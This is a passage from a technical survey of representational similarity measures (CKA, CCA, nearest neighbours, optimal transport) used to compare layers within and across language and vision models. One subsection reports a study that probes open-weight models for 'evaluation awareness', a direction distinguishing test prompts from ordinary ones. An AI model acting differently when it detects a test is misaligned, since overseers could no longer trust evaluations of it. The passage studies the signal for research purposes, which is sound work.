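An update one fifth the size of the stream (ε = 0.2) gives a CKA of 0.96, and an update one tenth the size of the stream (ε = 0.1) gives 0.99. The score stays so high because it depends on ε² rather than ε.

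If every layer adds an update of this kind, the variance after layer ℓ is 1 + ℓε², and the CKA between an earlier layer a and a later layer b is the ratio of their variances:

linear CKA = (1 + aε²) / (1 + bε²)

With ε = 0.2, the CKA between the starting stream and layer 10 is 0.71, and between layers 20 and 30 it is 0.82. In the heatmap, CKA falls gradually away from the diagonal. It falls more slowly in later layers, where an update of the same size is smaller relative to the stream. This pattern occurs even though the updates are unrelated and no layer has a special role. A boundary appears if one layer's update is much larger than the others. For example, an update as large as the stream gives a CKA of only 0.5 across that layer.

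Real updates are usually correlated with the stream, and this correlation can raise or lower CKA. An update that only scales up the stream leaves CKA at 1 whatever its size, but one that cancels the largest component can lower it sharply. Whatever the correlation, if the update changes the centred Gram matrix by a fraction r of its size, with r below 1, CKA cannot fall below √(1 − r²). For example, a change of 10% leaves CKA at 0.995 or higher.

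Experiments on vision transformers support this explanation. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues measured the ratio of the size of the stream entering each part of a layer to the size of the update that part adds. The ratio was much higher in a vision transformer than in a ResNet. They also trained vision transformers with the residual connections removed from one layer. The heatmap split in two at that layer, with very little similarity between the layers before and after it. Removing the connections from a layer in the middle of the network reduced performance by 4%.

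With all their residual connections in place, vision transformers had much more uniform heatmaps than ResNets. Their lower and higher layers were highly similar, whereas the ResNets' layers fell into clear stages. The vision transformers' heatmaps also had a fine grid pattern. Raghu and colleagues had recorded activations inside the layers, such as the outputs of normalisation steps, as well as the layers' outputs.

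The same gradual pattern occurs in text models. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Its CKA heatmap has a strong diagonal, with nearby layers more similar than distant ones, which the paper interprets as a smooth change in the representation with depth. But the calculation above gives the same kind of heatmap for unrelated random updates, so a strong diagonal is weak evidence of gradual refinement.

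### Blocks in language models

Fine-tuning can turn a gradual heatmap into one with two blocks. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, fine-tuned the encoders RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA on 12 language tasks. They recorded the vector of the special summary token, which the final classifier takes as input, so each text supplied one row of each layer's activation matrix.

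Before fine-tuning, the similarity between two ALBERT layers fell gradually with the distance between them. After fine-tuning, the layers of RoBERTa and ALBERT formed two distinct clusters on almost every task. When ALBERT was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the first cluster covered roughly the first 10 layers and the second covered the last 14. The early layers still resembled those of the untuned model, but the later ones resembled none of its layers. ELECTRA showed at most a faint version of the pattern.

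ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so its clusters cannot come from layers with differently specialised weights. Phang and colleagues suggest that sharing weights makes abrupt changes harder, which would explain why RoBERTa often had sharper clusters.

Using the same token position in every text also rules out one artefact, because a massive activation with nearly the same value in every text disappears when each column's mean is subtracted. The clusters could still come from another dominant direction, such as one that separates the possible answers. In that case, the later layers would be a real stage in which the model represents its answer, even though a single component would determine their CKA.

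In Pythia-6.9B, a 32-layer left-to-right model, Brown and colleagues found three blocks: the first three layers, the last layer alone, and everything in between. CKA was relatively high within a block and low between blocks. The 1B and 1.4B Pythia models also had an early block of three layers, but the early block in the 2.8B model had only two. The researchers noted that these blocks resemble those in image classifiers, but the heatmap does not show whether the same mechanism produced both.

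### Finding the boundaries

Recent work often replaces a visual judgement of the heatmap with a score for each possible boundary. Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, compare each row of the heatmap with the next:

δ(ℓ) = √(Σⱼ (M(ℓ+1, j) − M(ℓ, j))²)

where M(ℓ, j) is the CKA between layers ℓ and j. Suppose a model has four layers in two blocks, with a CKA of 1 within each block and 0.2 between them. The first two rows of the heatmap are 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2, and the last two are 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1. The score is 0 within each block and √(4 × 0.8²) = 1.6 at the boundary.

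In Qwen3-4B, this method found several boundaries and two large groups of layers in the middle. Llama-3.1-8B was almost uniform except for its first and last layers. However, the researchers reduced their data to 32 rows per layer by averaging across blocks of tokens and across 200 conversations. They then used standard CKA, which is badly biased with so few rows. By the formula given earlier, two unrelated random layers of width 4,096 would score about 0.99. Some of Llama's uniformity may therefore come from this bias.

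Goel and colleagues compared two methods for choosing layers whose activations help a small model draft text for a larger one. The first chooses layers by how evenly their variance is spread over directions, and the second also uses CKA boundaries. The first method, with three layers, gave the best average results, so adding the boundaries did not improve the choice in this application.

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung et al., 2025) uses a more local score, the average CKA between a layer and its nearest neighbours on both sides. A low score marks a change point. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the representations of each text's last token changed most between layers 8 and 14 and very little after layer 15. The small changes in late layers could partly reflect the growth of the residual stream. But growth alone would put the largest changes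 at the very beginning, so it does not explain the low CKA in the middle layers.

Liu and colleagues then used CCA to compare only the largest principal components of neighbouring layers. The first component was nearly constant across depth. Similarity for the top three components dropped at the same layers as CKA, but similarity for the top ten did not. They concluded that the second and third components caused most of the shifts. Boundaries can therefore appear even when the largest component is stable, although in this case they depended on very few directions.

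*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a heatmap to compare how layers arrange directions associated with the tokens in the vocabulary, rather than their activations on a set of texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first transition was largely complete by layer 4, and the resulting arrangement lasted until the final layers. The paper chooses a range of layers for its experiments based on this block and four measurements other than CKA, including how strongly each layer's predictions concentrate on a few tokens.

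Another option is to compare the updates that layers add to the residual stream, which removes the overlap that the stream creates. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) applies a variant of CKA to the updates from each attention and feed-forward part of Qwen3.5, a model that uses full attention in only some of its layers. Similarity changes progressively over the layers before the first one with full attention, then drops sharply right after it. This boundary is easier to interpret than most because it matches a known change in the architecture.

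*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* looks for structure among sites within layers as well as between layers. It computes CKA between every pair of recording sites, then uses diffusion-map embedding to give each site one coordinate. Sites with similar patterns of CKA to the rest of the model receive similar coordinates. The researchers averaged the coordinates within each layer and compared six base models with versions trained for reasoning. The overall profiles remained similar, but in each pair the largest changes fell within a continuous span covering 15% to 35% of the layers. The size of these changes was almost unrelated to how much each layer's weights had changed.

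### Stages of processing or a dominant direction

On the first reading, a block is a stage of processing. Its layers represent inputs similarly because they perform the same part of the task, and the boundaries between blocks mark where the next part begins. In the fine-tuned encoders, for example, the early layers resembled those of the pretrained model, and the later layers seemed to represent the answer.

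Under the second interpretation, a block shows only which layers share one dominant direction, and those layers may differ in almost everything else. This was the case in the large ResNets, and measurements on language models make it plausible there too.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in a model's middle layer lies along the first principal component. They used text from Wikipedia and treated every token as a row. These shares set a minimum for CKA. If two layers have the same first component and each has a share w of its variance in it, their CKA is at least

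w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

even if the rest of their activations are completely unrelated.

| Model | Share in the first component, w | Lowest possible CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | above 0.999 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 0.999 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 0.998 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 0.927 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 0.845 |

The second reading also predicts where the boundaries should be. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, which last from layer 2 to layer 30 of 32, would produce a short early block, a long middle one and a short final one, much like the three blocks in Pythia-6.9B. Delisle and Tan report that in Pythia-1.4B the first component explains much less of the variance in the final layer than in the middle, which would separate the last layer from the middle block. The evidence is indirect because Delisle and Tan did not compute CKA between layers,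 and the minimum applies only if the layers share their first component.

Both readings can be partly right. Massive activations affect how a model distributes its attention, so the layers that carry them may be a real stage in that respect. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the block that these layers also represent a text's content similarly.

### Checks on language models

Three kinds of check help to separate the readings:

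- Remove the largest component, or the tokens with extreme values, and compute the heatmap again. If the block disappears, it depended on them.
- Use different texts. A block caused by particular inputs should disappear when those inputs are absent.
- Skip, reorder or swap layers. If blocks are stages, exchanging layers within a block should do less damage than exchanging them across a boundary.

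The first check is the most direct, and Nguyen and colleagues ran it on image classifiers. For language models, Delisle and Tan took only the first step. Dropping the first token of each text cut the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Dropping that token should therefore reveal what else Llama's layers have in common, but Qwen would require removing more tokens or the component itself. *LastOPD* computes heatmaps with and without the largest coordinates, but it compares a student with its teacher. None of these studies reports a heatmap of one language model's own layers without the top component, so the cause of the blocks in Pythia-6.9B remains open.

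Nguyen and colleagues still found blocks in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 when the inputs were slightly corrupted photographs or photographs from CIFAR-100, but tissue scans gave very different heatmaps. Liu and colleagues found that the pattern of change points in the language model Llama-2-7B-Chat was consistent across datasets, so a few unusual texts probably did not cause it. Massive activations still could have, if the recorded tokens included them, because their values barely vary from text to text.

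The spans in the study of reasoning models depended more on the texts. The researchers located each span using 87 mathematics problems from MATH-500. When they used problems from the AIME 2024 competition instead, the new span overlapped the original in only two of the six pairs, and with AIME 2025 problems it overlapped in none. These spans mark differences between two versions of a model, so they are not the same as blocks within one model, but the result suggests that a span found with one set of texts may not be a fixed part of the model.

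Phang and colleagues tested whether the top layers of their fine-tuned encoders were necessary by removing them and sending an earlier layer's output straight to the final classifier. With its top four layers removed and no further training, RoBERTa classified 95.5% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 96.1% for the full model. ALBERT could lose an even larger fraction of its layers. ELECTRA, which lacked clear blocks, performed very poorly after losing almost any number of layers. In these three encoders, the heatmap correctly indicated which models had unnecessary top layers.

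They also skipped runs of layers inside fine-tuned RoBERTa models. Skipping one layer often made little difference, except for the first, which mattered a great deal on several tasks. Skipping several of the later layers was often harmless, but skipping more than two consecutive middle layers badly hurt performance on two of the sentence-comparison tasks.

Pretrained models that have not been fine-tuned for one task show a related pattern. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped layers, reordered them and ran them in parallel without further training. They found that the middle layers were surprisingly uniform, while the lower and final layers differed. These changes hurt performance less on some kinds of task than on others. The division into lower, middle and final layers resembles the blocks in Pythia-6.9B and supports the idea of stages. However,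 skipping or moving a layer that adds only a small update leaves most of the residual stream intact, whatever the layer does. A test of whether blocks are stages would therefore have to compare swapping layers within a block with swapping them across a block boundary, using layers whose updates are similar in size.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned several models, each on five datasets, then replaced small groups of neighbouring layers with their versions from before fine-tuning and measured the loss. In the four Llama chat models and Phi-3-mini, the loss was higher when the replaced layers were those where the original model's representations changed most from one layer to the next. The rank correlation between the loss and the neighbour-CKA score, where a low score means a large change, ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. In the base version of Llama-2-7B, it was only −0.31 to 0.15. Change points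 therefore indicated which layers mattered most in fine-tuning the chat models but not the base model, so they are not a general guide to function.

In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, the researchers copied the weights of each span from the reasoning-trained model into an instruction-tuned model with the same architecture. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 problems, 4.2 on AIME 2024 and 5.1 on AIME 2025, while copying spans that did not overlap the chosen one lowered accuracy on average. Spans of the same width located by the largest changes in the layers' CKA profiles gave lower average accuracy than those located by coordinates derived from the full set of CKA scores, in all 18 combinations of model and test.

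## Matching layers between models of different sizes

The layers of a 32-layer model have no built-in counterparts in an 80-layer model, so researchers use similarity scores to match layers. They can first test a score on networks that share an architecture, where each layer has a known counterpart.

### The layer identification test

Kornblith and colleagues introduced this check. They trained ten copies of a network from different random starts. For each layer in one copy, they found the most similar layer in each of the other copies, and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same position. They ran this check on a small image classifier and on the encoders of their ten translation models, each of which has 12 sublayers (six attention and six feed-forward).

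| Score | Image classifier | Transformer encoder, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 75.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear regression (R²) | 45.4% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.4 times the median distance | 99.1% | 98.1% |

Guessing would find the right layer about 11% of the time for the classifier and 8% for the encoder. On the classifier, CKA almost always found the right layer, while the CCA family did no better than guessing. CKA's normalisation was essential, because linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without it, was right only 22.2% of the time.

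The scores ranked differently on the encoders. Every score did much better than guessing, but linear CKA was one of the weakest. Its accuracy varied with the recording site, from 73.6% in the residual stream to 95.6% just after the learned rescaling that follows normalisation. Comparisons of language models usually use the residual stream. In a later test on small vision transformers, linear CKA identified only about a third of the layers.

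One possible reason CCA does better on the encoder than on the classifier is that the encoder's sublayers all have the same width. The classifier's layers vary in width, and CCA can find good matches in a wide layer just because there are more directions to choose from.

Kornblith and colleagues also found that wider image classifiers resembled one another more, and that similarity levelled off at smaller widths for early layers than for later ones. A network was usually more similar to others of its own width than to the widest network. For a classifier and a residual network with different numbers of layers, only CKA showed a meaningful correspondence between their layers.

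The identification test has known correct answers only because the networks share an architecture, and even then it assumes that layers in the same position perform the same function. For models of different sizes, nobody knows the correct match in advance, and the result depends on the matching rule as well as the score.

### Four matching rules

Suppose model A has three layers, model B has four, and a researcher has computed these similarity scores:

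| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| A3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

**Equal relative depth** matches each of A's layers to the layer of B at the nearest relative depth, without using the scores. A's layers are at depths of 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and B's are at 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, so A's layers match B1, B3 and B4. The result can depend on how depth is measured. If the first layer counts as 0 and the last as 1, A2 is equally close to B2 and B3.

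**Best score per layer** takes the highest score in each row, which matches A1 to B1 and both A2 and A3 to B3, leaving B2 and B4 unmatched. The result also depends on the direction of the search, because A2's best match is B3 but B3's best match is A3.

**Best order-preserving assignment** gives each layer of A a different partner, requires the partners to be in the same order as A's layers, and maximises the total score. There are only four possibilities here:

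| Partners of A1, A2 and A3 | Total score |
|---|---|
| B1, B2, B3 | 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.85 = 2.55 |
| B1, B3, B4 | 0.90 + 0.82 + 0.75 = 2.47 |
| B1, B2, B4 | 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.75 = 2.45 |
| B2, B3, B4 | 0.70 + 0.82 + 0.75 = 2.27 |

The best assignment is B1, B2 and B3. A2 gives up 0.02 by moving to B2, which leaves B3 free for A3. For large models, a computer can find the best assignment without listing them all. Let T(i, j) be the best total for the first i layers of A using only the first j layers of B. Then

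T(i, j) = max( T(i, j − 1), T(i − 1, j − 1) + S(i, j) )

where S(i, j) is the score of the pair. The first option leaves layer j of B unused, and the second pairs it with layer i of A. The rule has to leave some layers out: matching 32 layers with 80 leaves 48 of the 80 without a partner.

**Optimal transport** lets a layer divide itself among several partners. Each layer of A has a third of the total weight to give away, and each layer of B must receive exactly a quarter. Among all the ways to do this, the rule picks the one with the highest average score. The best plan for the example is:

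| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 | 3/12 |

The plan's average score is 0.81, compared with 0.85 for the order-preserving assignment and 0.86 for the best score per layer. It is lower because the plan has to use B4, which doesn't match any layer especially well. But the plan includes every layer of both models and is the same whichever model comes first.

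None of these assignments shows how strong the correspondence is. If all the scores in the example were squeezed into the range 0.80 to 0.81 with their relative spacing unchanged, all four rules would give the same matches.

### CKA across the Pythia family

Brown and colleagues used CKA to compare the 1B, 1.4B and 2.8B Pythia models with the 6.9B model. They recorded the residual stream after each layer on sequences of 1,024 tokens, treating each token as a row. They used the unbiased estimate of HSIC and averaged the scores over 1,000 sequences.

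The early layers of all the models were highly similar. Brown and colleagues suggest that these layers all combine tokens into more useful units, such as the compound "birthday party". The middle layers of the 1B and 1.4B models also resembled those of the 6.9B model. But the heatmaps showed blocks, as they did within single models, so a middle layer in one model resembled many layers in the other. Within a block, tiny differences between scores determine which layer ranks first, so matching each layer to its highest-scoring counterpart is unreliable.

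The 2.8B model was an exception. Its middle layers had low similarity to those of all three other models. Its performance gave no warning of this, since the original evaluations of the Pythia family had shown steady improvement with size. Brown and colleagues point to an irregularity in its design:

| Model | Width of each attention head | Coordinates per head that encode position |
|---|---|---|
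| Pythia-1B | 256 | 64 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 128 | 32 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 80 | 20 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 128 | 32 |

An attention head is one of several parallel units in the attention part of a layer. The 2.8B model's heads are unusually narrow for its size, but Brown and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation for the scores. Testing it would require training a 2.8B model with wider heads. A difference in the models' extreme activations might also explain the scores, and recalculating them without those activations would test this with much less compute.

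### Nearest neighbours across model families

Scores based on nearest neighbours show a clearer order. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open-weight language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from five developers. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the last token's vector after every layer. They calculated the mutual nearest neighbours score for every pair of layers, using cosine distance and ten neighbours per text.

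One example is a text about an ice-climbing series. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of its ten neighbours. Many of those texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 shared six neighbours, and none of the ten neighbours at Llama's layer 30 had been among the ten at its layer 10. The neighbours therefore changed with depth in a similar way in both models.

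This pattern held across the collection. In the heatmaps, the highest scores ran roughly from corner to corner, so the most similar layers were at similar relative depths. The best matches were about as strong in the middle of the models as at either end.

Equal relative depth is only an approximation. In the example, layer 10 of 32 is at a depth of 31%, while layer 20 of 42 is at 48%. The gap can be larger when the models differ more in size. Wolfram and Schein report that the early layers of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, correspond almost one-to-one with those of Mistral-7B, which has 32. If layer 15 of the 70B model matches layer 15 of Mistral, for instance, equal relative depth would wrongly pair it with layer 6. They also report that the large model's middle layers correspond to far fewer layers in the small one, and that the late layers are all fairly similar. Wolfram and Schein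 suggest that every model needs a similar number of steps to parse its input, while the more abstract work in the middle can take fewer steps in a small model.

To test whether the diagonal could be due to chance, they compared the average score near it with the average elsewhere. Neighbouring cells in a heatmap are not independent, so they built 100,000 scrambled versions of each heatmap from 5×5 blocks of cells. This kept the local patterns but broke up the large-scale one. The diagonal was significant for every pair of models, and the largest p-value was 0.00484. With 10×10 blocks, the largest was 0.0154.

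The test is less demanding for models that differ greatly in depth. For models with n and m layers, where n is the larger number, "near the diagonal" means every cell with

j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m

where i is the layer in the deeper model and j the layer in the other. If both models have 32 layers, this is just the 32 cells on the diagonal. For 80 and 32 layers, it covers 1,568 of the 2,560 cells, or 61% of the heatmap. A significant result then means that early layers do not match late ones, but it does not show that matches lie at equal relative depth.

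The pattern also depends on the texts:

- On random strings of letters, numbers and punctuation, the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers of all models grouped the strings by their last few characters, so they resembled one another regardless of depth. Middle layers differed between models.
- When one model read English book passages and the other read their German translations, the scores were lower and the diagonal was faint. The middle layers were the most similar.
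- The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B matched at all depths on web text. On prompts that test how well a model follows instructions, their late layers were much less alike.

Layers that match on news articles may not match on instructions, so researchers who want to match layers for a particular purpose should use texts suited to that purpose.

### Optimal transport between language models

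Shah and Khosla (2025) apply the transport rule twice in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*. For each pair of layers, they first find the best match between individual coordinates, where the distance between two coordinates is 1 minus their correlation. They then use the total distance for each pair of layers in a second transport problem, which matches whole layers.

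They tested the method on Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models, with activations averaged over the tokens of 2,552 prompts. The two plans together predict one model's activations from the other's. The score is the average correlation between predicted and actual coordinates on prompts that the researchers had held back:

| Models | Transport plan | Plan with its layers shuffled | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
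| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| Llama 1B and Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3B and Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |

The transport plan always scored highest, but only 0.009 to 0.048 above the version with shuffled layers. Shah and Khosla expected this control to do reasonably well because it still matches coordinates as well as possible within each pair of layers. But the shuffled version also beat the best single layer in four of the six comparisons, so much of the method's advantage may come from blending several layers, regardless of which ones. The method gave a clearer result for brain scans of four people looking at the same photographs, where shuffling the brain regions lowered the scores from about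 0.20–0.24 to 0.11–0.14.

The plans matched early layers with early layers and late layers with late ones. They often matched one layer of a shallower model to several consecutive layers of a deeper one, which Shah and Khosla interpret as the deeper model dividing one stage of processing into several steps.

Some of this spreading follows from the rule. Llama-3.2 1B has 16 layers and the 3B version has 28. Each layer of the smaller model must distribute 1/16 of the total weight, but each layer of the larger model can receive only 1/28, so every layer of the smaller model is matched to at least two layers of the larger one. The rule doesn't require these matches to be consecutive or to follow the same order in both models, so the fact that they do both is the evidence for a shared order.

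In these experiments, choosing the best-scoring match for each layer gave no clear order with transport costs, RSA or linear regression. Wolfram and Schein found a clear order using the same rule with nearest neighbours, so transport is not necessary to reveal one. The two studies also used different texts, and one averaged over tokens while the other used the last token.

Matching coordinates has another drawback for transformers, because rotating the residual stream changes the match. Shah and Khosla developed a version that also searches for the best rotation. On vision transformers, it gave more orderly plans and much better predictions, with the score for a small and a large DINOv2 model rising from 0.353 to 0.778. But it required too much computation to run on the language models. Even without rotations, the computation required grows slightly faster than the cube of the layers' width.

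### Chance similarity and the best of many pairs

Researchers who compare models of different sizes often also ask whether larger models resemble one another more than smaller ones do. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two effects can make larger models look more alike even when they are unrelated.

The first effect is that, with a fixed number of inputs, the upward bias of standard CKA grows with layer width. For two unrelated random layers and 1,024 texts, the formula in the section on RSA and CKA gives about 0.43 if both layers have a width of 768, and 0.80 if both have a width of 4,096.

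Scores based on neighbours hardly have this problem. If a score compares the k nearest neighbours of each input in two unrelated layers, the layers share a fraction k/(n − 1) of them on average, where n is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,024 texts, this is about 0.01 at any width. The scores in Wolfram and Schein's study had a chance level of 0.005.

The second effect comes from depth. Researchers often summarise a whole heatmap by its highest score. If each pair of unrelated layers has a 5% chance of exceeding some threshold, and the pairs are independent, the best of the 12 pairs in the three-by-four example exceeds it 46% of the time. Models with 80 and 32 layers provide 2,560 pairs. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum for unrelated models is at most

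μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ describes how much chance scores vary, M is the number of pairs and C is a constant. The logarithm makes this bound grow slowly. Neighbouring layers are also similar to each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than M.

Choosing the best score for each layer causes the same inflation, because it takes the maximum over a row of scores. Matching layers at equal relative depth avoids this by fixing the pairs before anyone looks at the scores.

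### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct both effects by measuring what the same analysis gives when the inputs no longer correspond:

- Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, T.
- Shuffle the rows of one model's activation matrices, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and compute the maximum again.
- Repeat the shuffle many times (200 in their synthetic tests).
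- Put T and all the shuffled maxima in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
- Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

A calibrated score of 0 means that the result is no higher than chance often produces, while identical representations still score 1. The p-value is the share of all the maxima, including T itself, that are at least as large as T. Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity among neighbouring layers. The calibration also has to include taking the maximum, because when the researchers calibrated each pair separately and then took the maximum, the result still rose with depth.

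Calibration can reverse a ranking. Suppose two narrow models have a maximum CKA of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.45, while two wide models have a maximum of 0.88 and a threshold of 0.80. The calibrated scores are 0.35/0.55 = 0.64 for the narrow pair and 0.08/0.20 = 0.40 for the wide pair.

The researchers applied the method to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. They compared three families of language models with five families of vision models on 1,024 pictures and their captions, which gave 204 pairs of models. For each score, they measured how strongly it correlated with the language models' performance ranking:

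| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Most of the apparent trend in CKA and Procrustes was therefore due to width and depth, while the trend in neighbours remained after calibration. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which compares distances between close inputs, showed no similarity after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how far apart they are. They found a similar pattern between video and language models. Neither experiment compares two language models, so they don't show whether CKA between language models of increasing size would also lose its trend.

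In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that only local structure converges. They point out that CKA differs from a neighbour score both in covering the whole set of inputs and in comparing the sizes of distances. To separate these two differences, they compute each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. Their global score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common, regardless of the links' lengths.

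They then add a requirement that the lengths agree. Each shared link, or each shared neighbour in the local version, counts with a weight of

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ now sets how strict the comparison is. If one length is twice the other, the link counts half with τ = 1 and practically nothing with τ = 0.01.

After the same calibration, agreement on the links rose with the models' capability at both scales, but this trend flattened at both as the requirement on lengths became stricter. This suggests that the important difference is between which inputs are related and how far apart they are, rather than between local and global structure. However, the tree is partly a local measure, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links.

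Calibration matters less for matching layers within one pair of models. If all layers have about the same chance level, subtracting it leaves their ranking unchanged. However, the chance level can vary with depth if some layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions. Shuffling also assumes that rows are interchangeable, which tokens from the same text are not, so a calibration with one row per token needs shuffles that respect the grouping by text.

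### One property at different depths

Even a reliable match between layers does not necessarily show where a particular piece of information is easiest to find. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked for information that distinguishes prompts that test a model from ordinary ones.

For each layer of 11 models, Manek averaged the activations for each kind of prompt over 203 pairs and took the difference as a direction. He then measured how well positions along this direction separated 400 new prompts, 200 of each kind, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The table shows the layer that did best:

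| Model | Relative depth of the best layer | AUROC there |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.330 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.960 | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.970 | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.560 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.021 | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.031 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.885 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.976 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.304 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.375 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.430 | 0.694 |

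In Qwen and Gemma, the best layer was near the end in some of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest ones. The two Llama models showed no such shift, but they are close in size.

Wolfram and Schein included the same three sizes of Gemma 2 and found that their layers matched at broadly similar relative depths. Matching by relative depth would pair layer 41 of the 9B model, the best of its 42 layers for this property, with one of the last layers of the 27B model, but the 27B model's best layer was layer 14 of 46. The two results are compatible because a similarity score summarises how all the inputs are arranged, and one direction may contribute very little to that arrangement.

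The probe may have separated Qwen 14B's prompts by vocabulary. This model has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is the first layer. Manek recorded the residual stream before each layer's attention, and before the first layer's attention the stream contains only the embeddings of the separate tokens. Averaged over a prompt, these embeddings can show which words it contains but not how the words relate. This explanation is simpler than Manek's suggestion that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available from early on.

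The exact positions of the peaks are also uncertain. With 400 prompts, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02, so if several layers do almost equally well, which one ranks first can be due to chance. The Gemma 27B peak of 0.586 is not far above guessing. Manek notes that the method shows where a linear direction can recover the information, not where the model uses it.

Researchers transferring a probe from a small model to a larger one can use a similarity score to choose which layers to try first. Chen and colleagues used SVCCA this way before fitting their stitching layers. Researchers should still test the probe at several depths in the larger model, because the best layer for the property it detects may be far from the layer that matches best overall.

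## High similarity scores with different behaviour

Two layers can have a similarity score close to 1 and still lead to different outputs. The score summarises many inputs and directions, but the outputs may depend on a single direction with little variance or differ only on rare inputs. Stitching does not fully solve this problem, because a stitched model can perform well even when the two representations are dissimilar.

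### Small directions and rare inputs

The toy layers show why a low-variance direction can matter. The squashed copy of layer X, with its second coordinate multiplied by 0.01, has a linear CKA of 1.00 with layer Y. Upper layers that multiply this coordinate by 100 can identify questions perfectly from the squashed copy, but do no better than chance from Y.

Rare inputs have a similarly small effect on the score. Suppose two layers have identical activations on most texts, but unrelated activations of ordinary size on a fraction f of them. If all directions vary equally and the sample is large, linear CKA is about (1 − f)². With 10 unusual texts out of 10,000, the score is about 0.998, even if the two models behave entirely differently on those 10. If the sample contains none of the unusual texts, the score is 1.

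Similarity scores can also change when behaviour hardly does. Davari and colleagues changed a network's CKA heatmap while barely changing its accuracy. Usama and Chang cite a proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) that representational and functional similarity can be entirely independent in deep linear networks. How often the two differ in trained networks is an empirical question.

### Testing scores against behaviour

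In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) collected networks that differ in behaviour and checked whether similarity scores reflected the differences. The sensitivity and specificity tests that Balogh and Jelasity later applied to stitching come from this work. They also tested whether scores track how well networks perform on data unlike their training data, which CKA did not do well. Orthogonal Procrustes did consistently well across the tests.

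Ding and colleagues trace part of this difference to the formulas. Take two layers with the same principal components but different amounts of variance along them, and let sᵢ and tᵢ be their singular values. Then

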